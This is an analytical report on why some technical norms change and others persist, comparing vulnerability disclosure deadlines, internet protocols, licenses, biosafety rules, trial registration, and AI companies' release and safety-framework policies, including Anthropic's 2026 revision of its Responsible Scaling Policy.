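Users remain exposed until they install a patch, and the 90-day policy gave them no fixed time to do so. In 2020 Project Zero tried to address this with its "Full 90" policy, publishing details on day 90 even if the maker had patched earlier. It hoped makers would patch sooner to give their users more time. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how quickly makers developed patches, and makers still worried that details came out before most users had updated.

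Project Zero replaced this policy in 2021 with "90+30". If a maker patched within 90 days, the team waited another 30 before publishing the details. Willis acknowledged that this gave makers more time than before. He planned to shorten both periods gradually and thought 84 and 28 days were likely for 2022, but Project Zero kept 90+30 until November 2026. Although the periods stayed the same for almost six years, this was not lock-in, because Project Zero could have changed them without anyone's permission.

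Some delays happen before users can install a fix. Open source programmers often publish corrected code before they release an update, and attackers can read that code. In Schoen's data, this gap averaged 25 days for Google's Chrome browser and 61 days for WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari. Another delay, which Willis (2025) calls the "upstream patch gap", arises when one company writes a patch that other companies must build into their own products.

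In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing each report within a week to alert those other companies. Each announcement named the product, its maker, the date of the report and the deadline, but gave no technical details. The security expert Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change (Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

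The argument for a deadline depends heavily on *rediscovery*, which happens when someone else finds the same flaw independently. If nobody else would ever find it, the maker could take as long as it liked to fix the flaw. If a flaw has probability p of rediscovery within a year, and the risk is the same every day, the probability of rediscovery within d days is 1 − (1 − p)^(d/365).

| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
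|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 11% | 16% |
| 90% | 17% | 32% | 43% |

These annual rates are illustrative. A finder might want a shorter window when rediscovery becomes more common, but shortening it may achieve little. If the annual rate rises from 5 to 50 percent, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 still leaves the risk more than four times as high as before. To get back to the original 1.3 percent, the finder would have to publish after about a week.

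Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws for which a private group had written exploits, and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7 percent of such flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in browsers and Android, and put the figure at 15 to 20 percent. The estimates differ partly because many people search popular products for flaws, while a group that writes exploits prefers flaws that others are unlikely to notice.

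In the Android data, about 20 percent of flaws had a second finder within 90 days. If the risk were the same every day, an annual rate of 20 percent would give only about 5 percent in that time. Second finders therefore tended to appear soon after the first, perhaps because people examine new code at the same time or with the same new tools. If second finders generally appear this early, the table understates the danger during the window.

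Both studies predate AI models that can find serious flaws. Anthropic now reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure. A recent example comes from PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find one of two serious PHP flaws, and that another company, Wiz, independently found both. This single case can't show how often rediscovery happens.

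Even if the rate of rediscovery were high, a shorter window would help users only if makers responded by working faster. Suppose that the rate is 50 percent a year and the maker needs 60 days to write a patch whatever the deadline. With a 90-day window, there is an 11 percent chance that someone else finds the flaw before the patch is ready. Shortening the window to 30 days would let every attacker read about the flaw on day 30 and use it for a month before the patch is ready. If the shorter deadline instead gets the maker to finish in 30 days, the chance that someone else finds the flaw first falls to 5.5 percent.

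### The revision of November 2026

Project Zero changed its policy on 13 November 2026 and Anthropic followed three days later. Both policies cover flaws in software and devices, not flaws in AI models themselves.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure window | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | For reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |
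| If the maker patches early | Details still come out when the window ends | Full details come out 30 days after the patch |
| If attackers already use the flaw | Google's separate policy applies | 7 days |

Project Zero has abolished the grace period and will publish flaws on schedule whether or not a patch exists. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains why. Language models help attackers find flaws and make it more likely that several people find the same one. Attackers can also use them to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for another 30 days gives users a false sense of safety. The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves it little time to negotiate over each one.

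For now, this returns Project Zero to the Full 90 rule of 2020. It will publish a flaw's details later than under 90+30 if the maker patches before day 60, and earlier if the maker patches after that. The same rule did not noticeably speed up patches in 2020, so any improvement will probably have to come from the cuts to 60 and 30 days.

Project Zero phased in the cuts after consulting the makers that receive most of its reports. These makers worried most that an immediate change would expose unpatched flaws while makers were still improving their procedures. They also warned that makers might put Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe ones, or give up on a deadline they thought they could not meet. The 2019–2021 figures support this last concern, since Linux was the only maker in the table that averaged less than 30 days.

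Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons. The old windows rested on the assumptions that people would write the patches and that nobody else was likely to find the flaw soon, but AI models can now help with both patching and finding flaws. The company will also bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, rather than 30, if a maker doesn't respond. Its terms for serious flaws, 30 days for the repair and 30 more before full details are published, closely resemble those that Christey and Wysopal proposed in 2002.

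The two organizations disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is a fair reason not to assume a minor flaw will stay secret. But expected harm depends on both, so a maker who can't fix everything in 30 days does better to start with the worst flaws. Anthropic's longer window for less severe flaws allows for that.

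AI also weakens one of Project Zero's older arguments. The team had argued that publishing an unpatched flaw did little to help attackers, because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skill and effort. If models can now do much of that work, publication harms users more than it used to, although secrecy also protects them less. Project Zero says makers should prepare for sudden disclosure anyway, for example by learning to switch off a vulnerable feature before a patch is ready. It will still make rare exceptions to its deadlines, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, for which it allowed 216 days.

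Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its existing 90-day deadline. It said that some serious flaws were still unpublished after that time, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The extension may have spared users some harm, but software makers who have seen one deadline slip have less reason to expect that a shorter one will be enforced.

So far, these are changes to two organizations' written policies. The 90-day norm will change in practice only if other finders adopt shorter deadlines and makers meet them.

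### Ten reports and one volunteer

A large company can move engineers to security work when it gets more reports. Open source maintainers, many of whom work in their spare time, face the same deadlines, as Shepherd (2026) points out in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Suppose a volunteer receives ten reports on the same day and needs five days to fix each flaw. The volunteer finishes on day 50, well within a 90-day window. With a 30-day window, the volunteer has patched six flaws by the deadline, and the finder publishes the other four unpatched.

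Anthropic says it will include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, and agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project. It also offers maintainers free scans of their code and, if they qualify, six months of free access to its models. A proposed patch saves the maintainer work, although they still have to check that it doesn't break anything. Pacing has a drawback, because the disclosure window begins only when the finder sends the report. While a flaw waits for Anthropic to report it, there is no deadline for fixing it, and someone else can discover it just as easily as after the report.

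Some repairs also involve many organizations. The response to the PHP flaws took two months, because distributors and hosting companies needed time to prepare before the details came out. OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage process for such cases, in which the maintainers decide who learns of the flaw early. It has not settled how long the window before disclosure should be and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for their views.

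### Rewards in return for silence

Finders who accept payment can lose the decision about publication. In a *bug bounty* program, a company pays people who report flaws in its products. Netscape announced one in October 1995 for a test version of its browser. RFPolicy strongly discouraged payment, which could look like extortion, and suggested public credit or free software instead. By 2009 several well-known researchers had objected to working for nothing and started a campaign called "No More Free Bugs". Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which run bounty programs for others, both started in 2012.

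Most bounty programs let the company decide whether and when anyone may publish the flaw, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure*. A finder who accepts those terms can't credibly threaten to publish, so the company is again free to delay. The terms are acceptable if the company fixes flaws promptly, and many researchers reasonably prefer being paid to arguing with the company. But they mean a large part of the community never adopted the 90-day norm. Project Zero can afford to refuse such terms because Google pays its researchers' salaries.

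### International standards and European law

Standards bodies and governments have gradually codified parts of the norm. *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), a history of disclosure policies, dates the main steps. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard on how makers should handle reports in November 2013, and one on disclosure itself in February 2014. Both standards are voluntary. In September 2020 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to publish policies for people who report flaws in their systems.

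The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, because it applies to companies that sell products with digital components. It entered into force in December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited flaws to the authorities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and meet the Act's other requirements for handling flaws.

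The reporting duty begins when a manufacturer learns of an attack, and the report goes to the authorities instead of the public. The duty therefore doesn't replace the disclosure window, which starts when a finder reports a flaw, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. Project Zero and Anthropic can still choose their own deadlines.

Writing disclosure rules into law could end researchers' freedom to set deadlines alone, as Belgium's law does for those who want its protection. Since February 2023, the law has protected researchers who test systems without permission, as long as they act without malice, do no more than necessary, and notify both the affected organization and the national cybersecurity center. They must also get the center's permission before they publish.

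## What separates the norms that changed from those that did not

Google can change its disclosure window with an announcement, but Linux's maintainers could not change its license even if most of them wanted to. The table compares nine norms on the features most likely to explain such differences. It lists two parts of the NIH Guidelines separately because NIH relaxed one within five years and barely changed the other in fifty.

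| Norm | Layer | Time taken | Who could act alone | Old and new side by side? | Gatekeeper | Revision clause | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the origin of routes | Rule | About 15 years to cover 70% of address blocks | Each network, with some benefit | Yes | Registries and big carriers, in part | No | Carriers rejecting false routes; China's 2026 campaign |
| Signing domain names | Rule | 7% of domains after 28 years | Owners, but only if others check | Yes | None | No | None strong enough |
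| Encrypting web pages | Rule | 21 slow years, then about five to reach 95% of page loads | Each site owner | Yes | Browser makers | No | Surveillance disclosures, free certificates, browser penalties |
| Linux's license | None | No change since GPL version 3 appeared in 2007 | Nobody | Not in one program | None | Left out | GPL version 3 |
| Wikipedia's license | Rule | About 18 months | Nobody; the FSF and Wikimedia acted together | Not in one article | Wikimedia | Yes | Trouble sharing text with other projects |
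| OpenSSL's license | Rule | About six years | Nobody, but the team could replace code | Not in one program | The team, for new code | No | Trouble combining OpenSSL with other programs |
| Containment of recombinant DNA | Numbers, then exemptions | Five years | NIH | Yes | NIH | Yes, with a procedure from 1978 | New expert judgment of the risk |
| Defining that research by technique | Scope | 50 years, and still a draft | NIH | Yes | NIH | Yes | NIH's 2026 overhaul |
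| Google's disclosure window | Numbers | Revised in 2015, 2020, 2021 and 2026 | Any finder | Yes | None | No | Disputes with makers, later AI tools |

### Explanations that fail on their own

A large installed base does not always prevent a norm from changing. The web had millions of sites and still moved to HTTPS within about five years. Over the same period, domain owners, who often also run websites, mostly ignored DNSSEC. A small community can switch everyone at once, which engineers call a flag day. The US research network ARPANET did this on 1 January 1983, when it permanently disabled its old protocol and every computer on it had to use TCP/IP, as Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond recount in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026). Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, considers flag days impractical or even impossible once many organizations are involved, so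 a large community has to change gradually.

Public failures don't explain the differences either. Routing security spread slowly even after the highly visible hijack of YouTube in 2008, and NIH relaxed its containment rules partly because there had been no accidents. A failure can determine when people start to act, as the surveillance disclosures of 2013 probably did for web encryption, but it doesn't change who bears the burden of a remedy and who benefits.

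Wikipedia changed its license quickly because the existing license had a revision clause permitting use of "any later version". Linux could have included the same clause but left it out. Provisions for revision do not fully explain which norms changed, however. NIH often used its revision procedure to adjust containment but not to reconsider the definition of recombinant DNA, and the web's norms changed without any such clause.

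Gatekeepers probably don't fully explain why some norms changed, since in the same comparison within NIH, one gatekeeper controlled both the norm that changed and the norm that didn't. Gatekeepers can also ask for changes that people have too little reason to make. Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses, while South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives. Thaler concludes that few of these measures gave companies enough benefit to drive significant adoption.

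Old and new coexisted in most of the cases, including DNSSEC, so coexistence can't explain why some changes succeeded and others failed. Thaler points out that a long overlap also makes the eventual change more painful, because people keep installing the old system in the meantime.

Finally, a norm may persist even when people can change their own practice without waiting for others. Website owners could offer HTTPS from the 1990s, but most didn't, because the benefit went mainly to their visitors.

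### Conditions that survive

The best-supported condition for changing a norm is that whoever switches first gains from it, even if nobody follows. A laboratory saved money as soon as NIH lowered a containment level. A finder who sets a deadline gets faster patches whatever other finders do. By contrast, a bank that signs its domain takes on a risk of outages and protects only some of its customers. Thaler reached the same view from partly different cases, and adds that the benefits should outweigh the drawbacks for each party separately. Routing fits less well. An address holder gains something by signing early, but coverage still grew slowly, so the size of the gain evidently matters too.

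When the first to switch would lose by it, a gatekeeper can offset that loss if compliance already takes little money or effort. Browser makers penalized HTTP heavily only after free certificates existed. China's registry covered most of the country's addresses within months by publishing records for the big providers. Bucknall and colleagues, who studied internet protocols to draw lessons for AI agents, partly credit the spread of HTTPS to a US requirement that federal websites support it by the end of 2016. The evidence for this condition is good but relies heavily on the web, where several pressures overlapped.

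Revision also requires that people who refuse cannot block everyone else. Wikipedia changed its license over the objections of some editors, and OpenSSL's developers deleted the code of those who refused. In Linux, each copyright holder can still block a license change. The evidence for this condition is only moderate, because all three cases involve copyright and Linux's leading maintainers didn't want the new license anyway.

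The cases offer weaker evidence that it helps to have a procedure for revision and a named person who decides. NIH changed its rules far more often once it had such a procedure. But expert opinion on the risk had also shifted in 1977, so the increase can't be attributed to the procedure alone.

### Loosening and tightening

These conditions are much easier to meet when a revision loosens a rule. Each member saves effort immediately, so nobody has to persuade or compel them. Laboratories did not resist exemption from the NIH Guidelines, and nearly all the OpenSSL contributors who answered accepted a license that made the code easier to combine with other programs.

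A tighter rule usually burdens a community's members and benefits other people. Version 3 of the GPL put new duties on device manufacturers, and the Linux kernel maintainers rejected it. When Redis and HashiCorp tightened their licenses, developers forked the code. Where tightening succeeded, the people who imposed it mostly didn't have to do the work. Browser makers imposed HTTPS on site owners, Google's researchers imposed deadlines on software makers, and in 1976 NIH imposed containment on the laboratories it funded.

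The recombinant DNA guidelines are therefore weaker evidence of adaptability than their reputation suggests. Most of the famous revisions loosened the rules, which is easier than tightening them. Fifty years on, the extension of the rules to dangerous microbes that nobody has modified, which would tighten them, is still a draft. Narrower additions, such as those for gene drives, kept the old definition of what the guidelines cover.

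How easily members accept a looser rule is also poor evidence of whether loosening it is wise. Loosening the rules for K-12 bacteria was wise, but when the risk falls on outsiders, members' approval mostly reflects what they save.

### The slow move to IPv6

The change from IPv4 to IPv6 is another test of these conditions. IPv4 has room for about 4 billion addresses, and by 1990 engineers could see that the internet would outgrow it. In December 1995 they published IPv6, whose addresses are four times as long. The two aren't directly compatible, so an operator who adds IPv6 has to keep running IPv4 until almost everyone else has moved. APNIC observed in 2020 that late adopters therefore set the timetable. IPv6 was also no faster or more secure than IPv4, so customers had no reason to ask for it.

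Under those conditions, IPv6 should spread slowly and lose out to a remedy that operators can adopt one at a time. *Network address translation* (NAT), which lets many devices share one IPv4 address, was that remedy. *Architectural innovation* (2012) describes NAT as arguably the inferior technology and attributes its popularity to its ability to succeed without universal adoption. By late 2024, some 20 billion devices were sharing about 3 billion IPv4 addresses, according to APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024).

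In March 2026, three decades after the first IPv6 specification, the share of users reaching Google over IPv6 passed 50 percent for the first time (Ford, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, 2026). APNIC measured 42 percent that April. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to APNIC's weighting of its sample by the number of internet users in each country. National figures vary widely, and Brazil reached 60 percent on 28 October (Telecompaper, *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*).

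Shares of traffic can differ greatly from shares of users. The network engineer Randy Bush objected that Google's figure reflects people watching YouTube, and put IPv6 at about 10 percent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle where networks connect (Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*). His figure covers only one exchange and misses the many videos that viewers receive from copies stored inside their own provider's network.

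IPv6 use grew fastest where an operator gained by moving first. Between 2012 and early 2018, IPv6's worldwide share rose from 0.5 to 17.4 percent. The central pool of IPv4 addresses had run out in 2011, and new 4G mobile networks could carry both IPv4 and IPv6 at no extra cost. Established companies had already paid for IPv4 equipment and wanted to keep using it, while newer ones such as Reliance Jio in India could save money by building mainly on IPv6. These differences between operators within one transition are better evidence for the first-mover condition than the slow average growth worldwide.

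In 2024 Geoff Huston of APNIC projected the trend in IPv6 adoption since 2020 forward in a straight line and found that it would reach 100 percent in late 2045. He also asked why anyone should complete the transition if the internet can run for decades without a unique address for every device. IPv4 prices support his doubt, since addresses sold for a fairly steady $26 to $42 each in 2024, with no sign of a growing shortage. Many operators who wait are therefore making a reasonable choice, but the delay leaves the internet as a whole with two systems to maintain and the complications of sharing addresses.

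### Journals that refused unregistered trials

Medical researchers changed a norm much faster. Companies and scientists tend to publish trials in which a treatment works and leave others unpublished, which makes treatments look better to doctors than they are. Registering every trial publicly when it starts would reveal the unpublished ones. Researchers had argued about this for more than thirty years, according to *The ICMJE and URM*, but registration remained largely voluntary.

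In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider only registered trials. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* required trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 to register by the start of enrollment, and gave older trials until 13 September 2005 to register. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the main US register before and after the September deadline.

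| Type of study and who registered it | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials, US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Trials, companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Trials, universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Observational studies, all sponsors | 2,128 | 3,359 |
| Total | 13,153 | 22,714 |

Much of the rise came in the weeks around the September deadline. US law already required companies to register some trials of drugs for serious conditions, but only those conducted under a particular type of federal application. Registered company studies outside that category rose from 77 to 1,348. The law didn't require those registrations, so the journals' policy almost certainly caused the increase. Scandals over undisclosed risks of the drugs Vioxx and Paxil had helped make the change possible, but Zarin said in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that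 the "avalanche" began only when the editors made their announcement.

The case meets the gatekeeper condition almost perfectly. Researchers need to publish, a free register already existed, and the editors who imposed the rule didn't have to fill in the forms. The editors had also promised to review the policy after two years. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) presented that review, reporting over 40,000 registered trials and widening the rule to preliminary trials starting from July 2008. A gatekeeper that wants a broader scope can therefore get one quickly, which suggests that NIH's fifty years had more to do with NIH than with scope itself.

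Getting researchers to register *before* enrollment has been harder. The timing is the point of the rule, because researchers who register late can adjust their stated aims to fit the results. *When are clinical trials registered?* (Harriman and Patel, 2016) found that only 31 percent of 108 trials published by one group of journals in 2013 had registered in time. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that had registered late, in an unapproved register or not at all. Other journals eventually published 155 of them, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. Because the sample contains only trials that broke the rule, it can't show how common late registration is. But it does show that researchers can get around a strict journal by publishing in a less strict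 one, whereas website owners have no such option when the most popular browser penalizes HTTP.

### When the text stays and its effect changes

A table of what changed can miss norms whose wording stayed the same while their effect didn't. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four kinds of change in political institutions:

- *Displacement* replaces old rules with new ones, as Chrome is doing with unencrypted pages.
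- *Layering* adds new rules beside or on top of the old. Signed routing records leave BGP in place, and IPv6 runs alongside IPv4.
- *Drift* leaves the rules alone while circumstances alter their effect. The GPL's copyleft condition applies when someone distributes a program, so it lost much of its force as companies began to run programs as online services instead.
- *Conversion* puts an existing rule to a new use. The FSF did this when it used its "any later version" clause to let Wikipedia move to another organization's license.

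They expect the kind of change to depend on whether defenders of the old rules can block reform and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules. Layering is more likely when defenders are strong and people have little freedom. This explains why, in the internet cases, engineers who can't remove an old protocol from other people's networks keep adding to it. Strong defenders and more freedom make drift more likely. If defenders are weak, reformers can displace a rigid rule or convert a flexible one.

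The theory also explains how practice can depart from a norm that nobody has repealed. The IETF's norm of strong security, for example, let operators turn the security features off. *SoK* (2016), a study of protocol design, examined complex protocols written to that standard and found that they either showed few signs of use or were installed without the full protection.

The NIH case fits the theory less well. NIH's definition of recombinant DNA was fairly rigid, and outsiders could not easily have stopped NIH from changing it, so displacement should have been feasible decades ago. Instead, NIH let the definition drift. The theory is more useful for predicting what form a change will take than whether anyone will bother to make it.

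### Nine famous cases

These conclusions rest on only nine norms. Even four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, more than nine norms can cover, so several explanations could fit equally well. The cases also overlap, since Google both makes the leading browser and runs Project Zero, and NIH accounts for two rows.

The available cases are also skewed toward famous ones, because people write histories of norms that changed dramatically or caused visible trouble, not of the thousands of small conventions that engineers quietly dropped or kept. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* has a similar bias, because it selected technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but held back from, such as geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Such cases can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it happens. IPv6 and trial registration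 are not a random sample either, and their outcomes were known before anyone applied these conditions to them.

The conditions for change look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. In 2019 Huston expected routing security to keep failing, shortly before coverage climbed. In 2022 he thought the move to IPv6 was nearing its end, but he withdrew that view two years later. A specialist with some of the best data available was too pessimistic about routing security and too optimistic about IPv6, so a list of conditions drawn up afterwards deserves modest confidence.

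Nobody can test how norms would have developed with free certificates in the 1990s or without NIH in the 1970s. The closest substitutes are comparisons between cases that have much in common, such as NIH's two norms, or company trials inside and outside the reach of US law. These comparisons deserve more weight than those between less similar groups, such as biologists and browser makers.

Changes now under way offer a fairer test of these conditions. If the conditions are correct, websites should quickly replace the certificates that Chrome will reject from March 2027, while networks will be slow to publish signed lists of their providers unless registries or big carriers press them. People who find vulnerabilities should readily adopt shorter disclosure windows, but the volunteers who have to write the patches should resist them much more.

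## Which AI safety norms have formed and how they have changed

AI researchers and companies have been writing safety norms for their own field since at least 2017. That January, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited researchers and executives to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The participants endorsed 23 principles, among them that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that AI systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict controls.

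The organizers kept only the principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported, which favored wording that few people would object to. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, complain that many of the principles are vague, and that experts and executives again set the terms of a public debate. They are right about the vagueness, since the principles contain no numbers and name no gatekeeper. Thousands of people have signed them, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking one. In March 2023 the institute cited them in an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading developer did so.

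Since then, more specific norms have formed on releasing models, publishing research, managing catastrophic risks and reporting flaws.

### Withholding a model

In February 2019, OpenAI set the first norm on model release. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version because it feared malicious uses, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term "responsible disclosure" came from software security, where delaying publication of a flaw gives the software maker time to write a patch. No patch could protect people from convincing fake text, so OpenAI's delay could only give them time to study misuse and build detectors.

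OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the AI company Hugging Face also chose not to release a large version of GPT-2, and researchers in Seattle withheld the large versions of a similar model, GROVER. But in August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized GPT-2. By the final stage, others had released even larger models, as OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledged, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

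A developer that withholds a model is in a weaker position than a researcher who keeps a software flaw secret, because any competitor with enough computing power can train a similar model, while the researcher may be the only one who knows about the flaw.

Staged release, in which developers delayed releasing a model's weights, gave way to not releasing them. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a paid service that ran on computers under its control. It kept the weights, earned money from the model and could cut off users who misused it. This arrangement was easier to sustain than staged release because a company gains from it even if no competitor copies it. Most leading American developers now treat their best models the same way.

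Other developers, including Meta and several Chinese companies, have published the weights of capable models, so the field has no single norm on weights. OpenAI itself published some in August 2025. It first trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This was a better test than anyone applied to GPT-2, and it was necessary because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

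The practice of withholding models returned in 2026 on a larger scale. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Conferences can act as gatekeepers for AI research, as journals do in medicine. In 2020 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. They told authors that reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and that anyone submitting theoretical work could simply write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

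The organizers reported that about 9 percent of submissions left out the statement and that the average statement was 147 words long. A separate ethics review had more force, since the organizers rejected four of the 13 papers they sent to ethics reviewers.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable to questions such as whether they had discussed negative effects on society, and a "no" did not disqualify a paper. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst and colleagues compiled the statements from all the 2020 papers and examined how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance than NeurIPS had provided.

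The organizers thus changed the rule on their own authority after a single year. They also widened its scope to include a paper's limitations, whether others can reproduce it, and the treatment of human subjects. By 2024 they were rejecting papers without review if the checklist was missing, so authors must include it but decide for themselves how to answer it.

A group of language technology conferences adapted the checklist. ICML, another large machine learning conference, began to require impact statements but offered a stock sentence for authors who felt they had nothing to highlight. Medical editors had refused unregistered trials, but NeurIPS decided not to refuse papers with poor statements. Word counts and checked boxes do not show whether any researcher chose a different project.

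### The if-then structure

A *frontier safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy that ties safety measures to the measured capabilities of its models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls working out the basic idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

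The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer must not go further until it has put a specified set of safeguards in place. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The third level, ASL-3, required stronger protection against the theft of model weights and against misuse. Anthropic met these requirements partly with programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined, intending to fill them in once it knew more.

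Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the policy would force the company to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, encourage competitors to write similar policies, and give governments a basis for laws. It also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade others to act.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks with thresholds for the risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the promises. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

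Such promises were easy to keep at first, because the strictest ones applied to models that nobody had built yet. They became harder to keep as the models improved, and the companies bound by them could also rewrite them.

| Date | Developer | Change | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests every six months instead of every three | Numbers |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a competitor reaches a threshold without equivalent ones | Rule |
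| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds a similar clause on competitors | Rule |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion as a category of risk | Scope |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Scope |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation | Scope |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its pledge to pause | Rule |

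Some of these changes are easy to defend. Anthropic (2026) writes in its log of the policy's versions that it finished one round of tests three days late and decided that a longer interval would produce better tests than rushing to meet the deadline. The May 2025 change looks harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. The companies had copied the structure of one another's frameworks without agreeing on their scope, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on whether a framework should cover a model's power to influence people.

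### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, still included a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest measures, including security good enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry.

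Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Longer studies were still running when better models came out. Second, governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had described the top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

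Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the policy put pressure on the people who judged whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold, because declaring one crossed could force a long pause. The company expected a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the required defenses by then without pausing, perhaps for years. He also thought that a lone pause would do little good while competitors continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who made the same point to TIME, arguing that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

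The critics' main complaint is that people had relied on the pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects what Anthropic's employees had said about it. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise.

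Anthropic's defenders point out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the clause on competitors had made the pledge conditional since 2024. But that clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross first. The critics therefore have the stronger case about what Anthropic promised and how much it changed. Anthropic is more convincing when it argues that one company could not have kept the promise, and several critics concede this.

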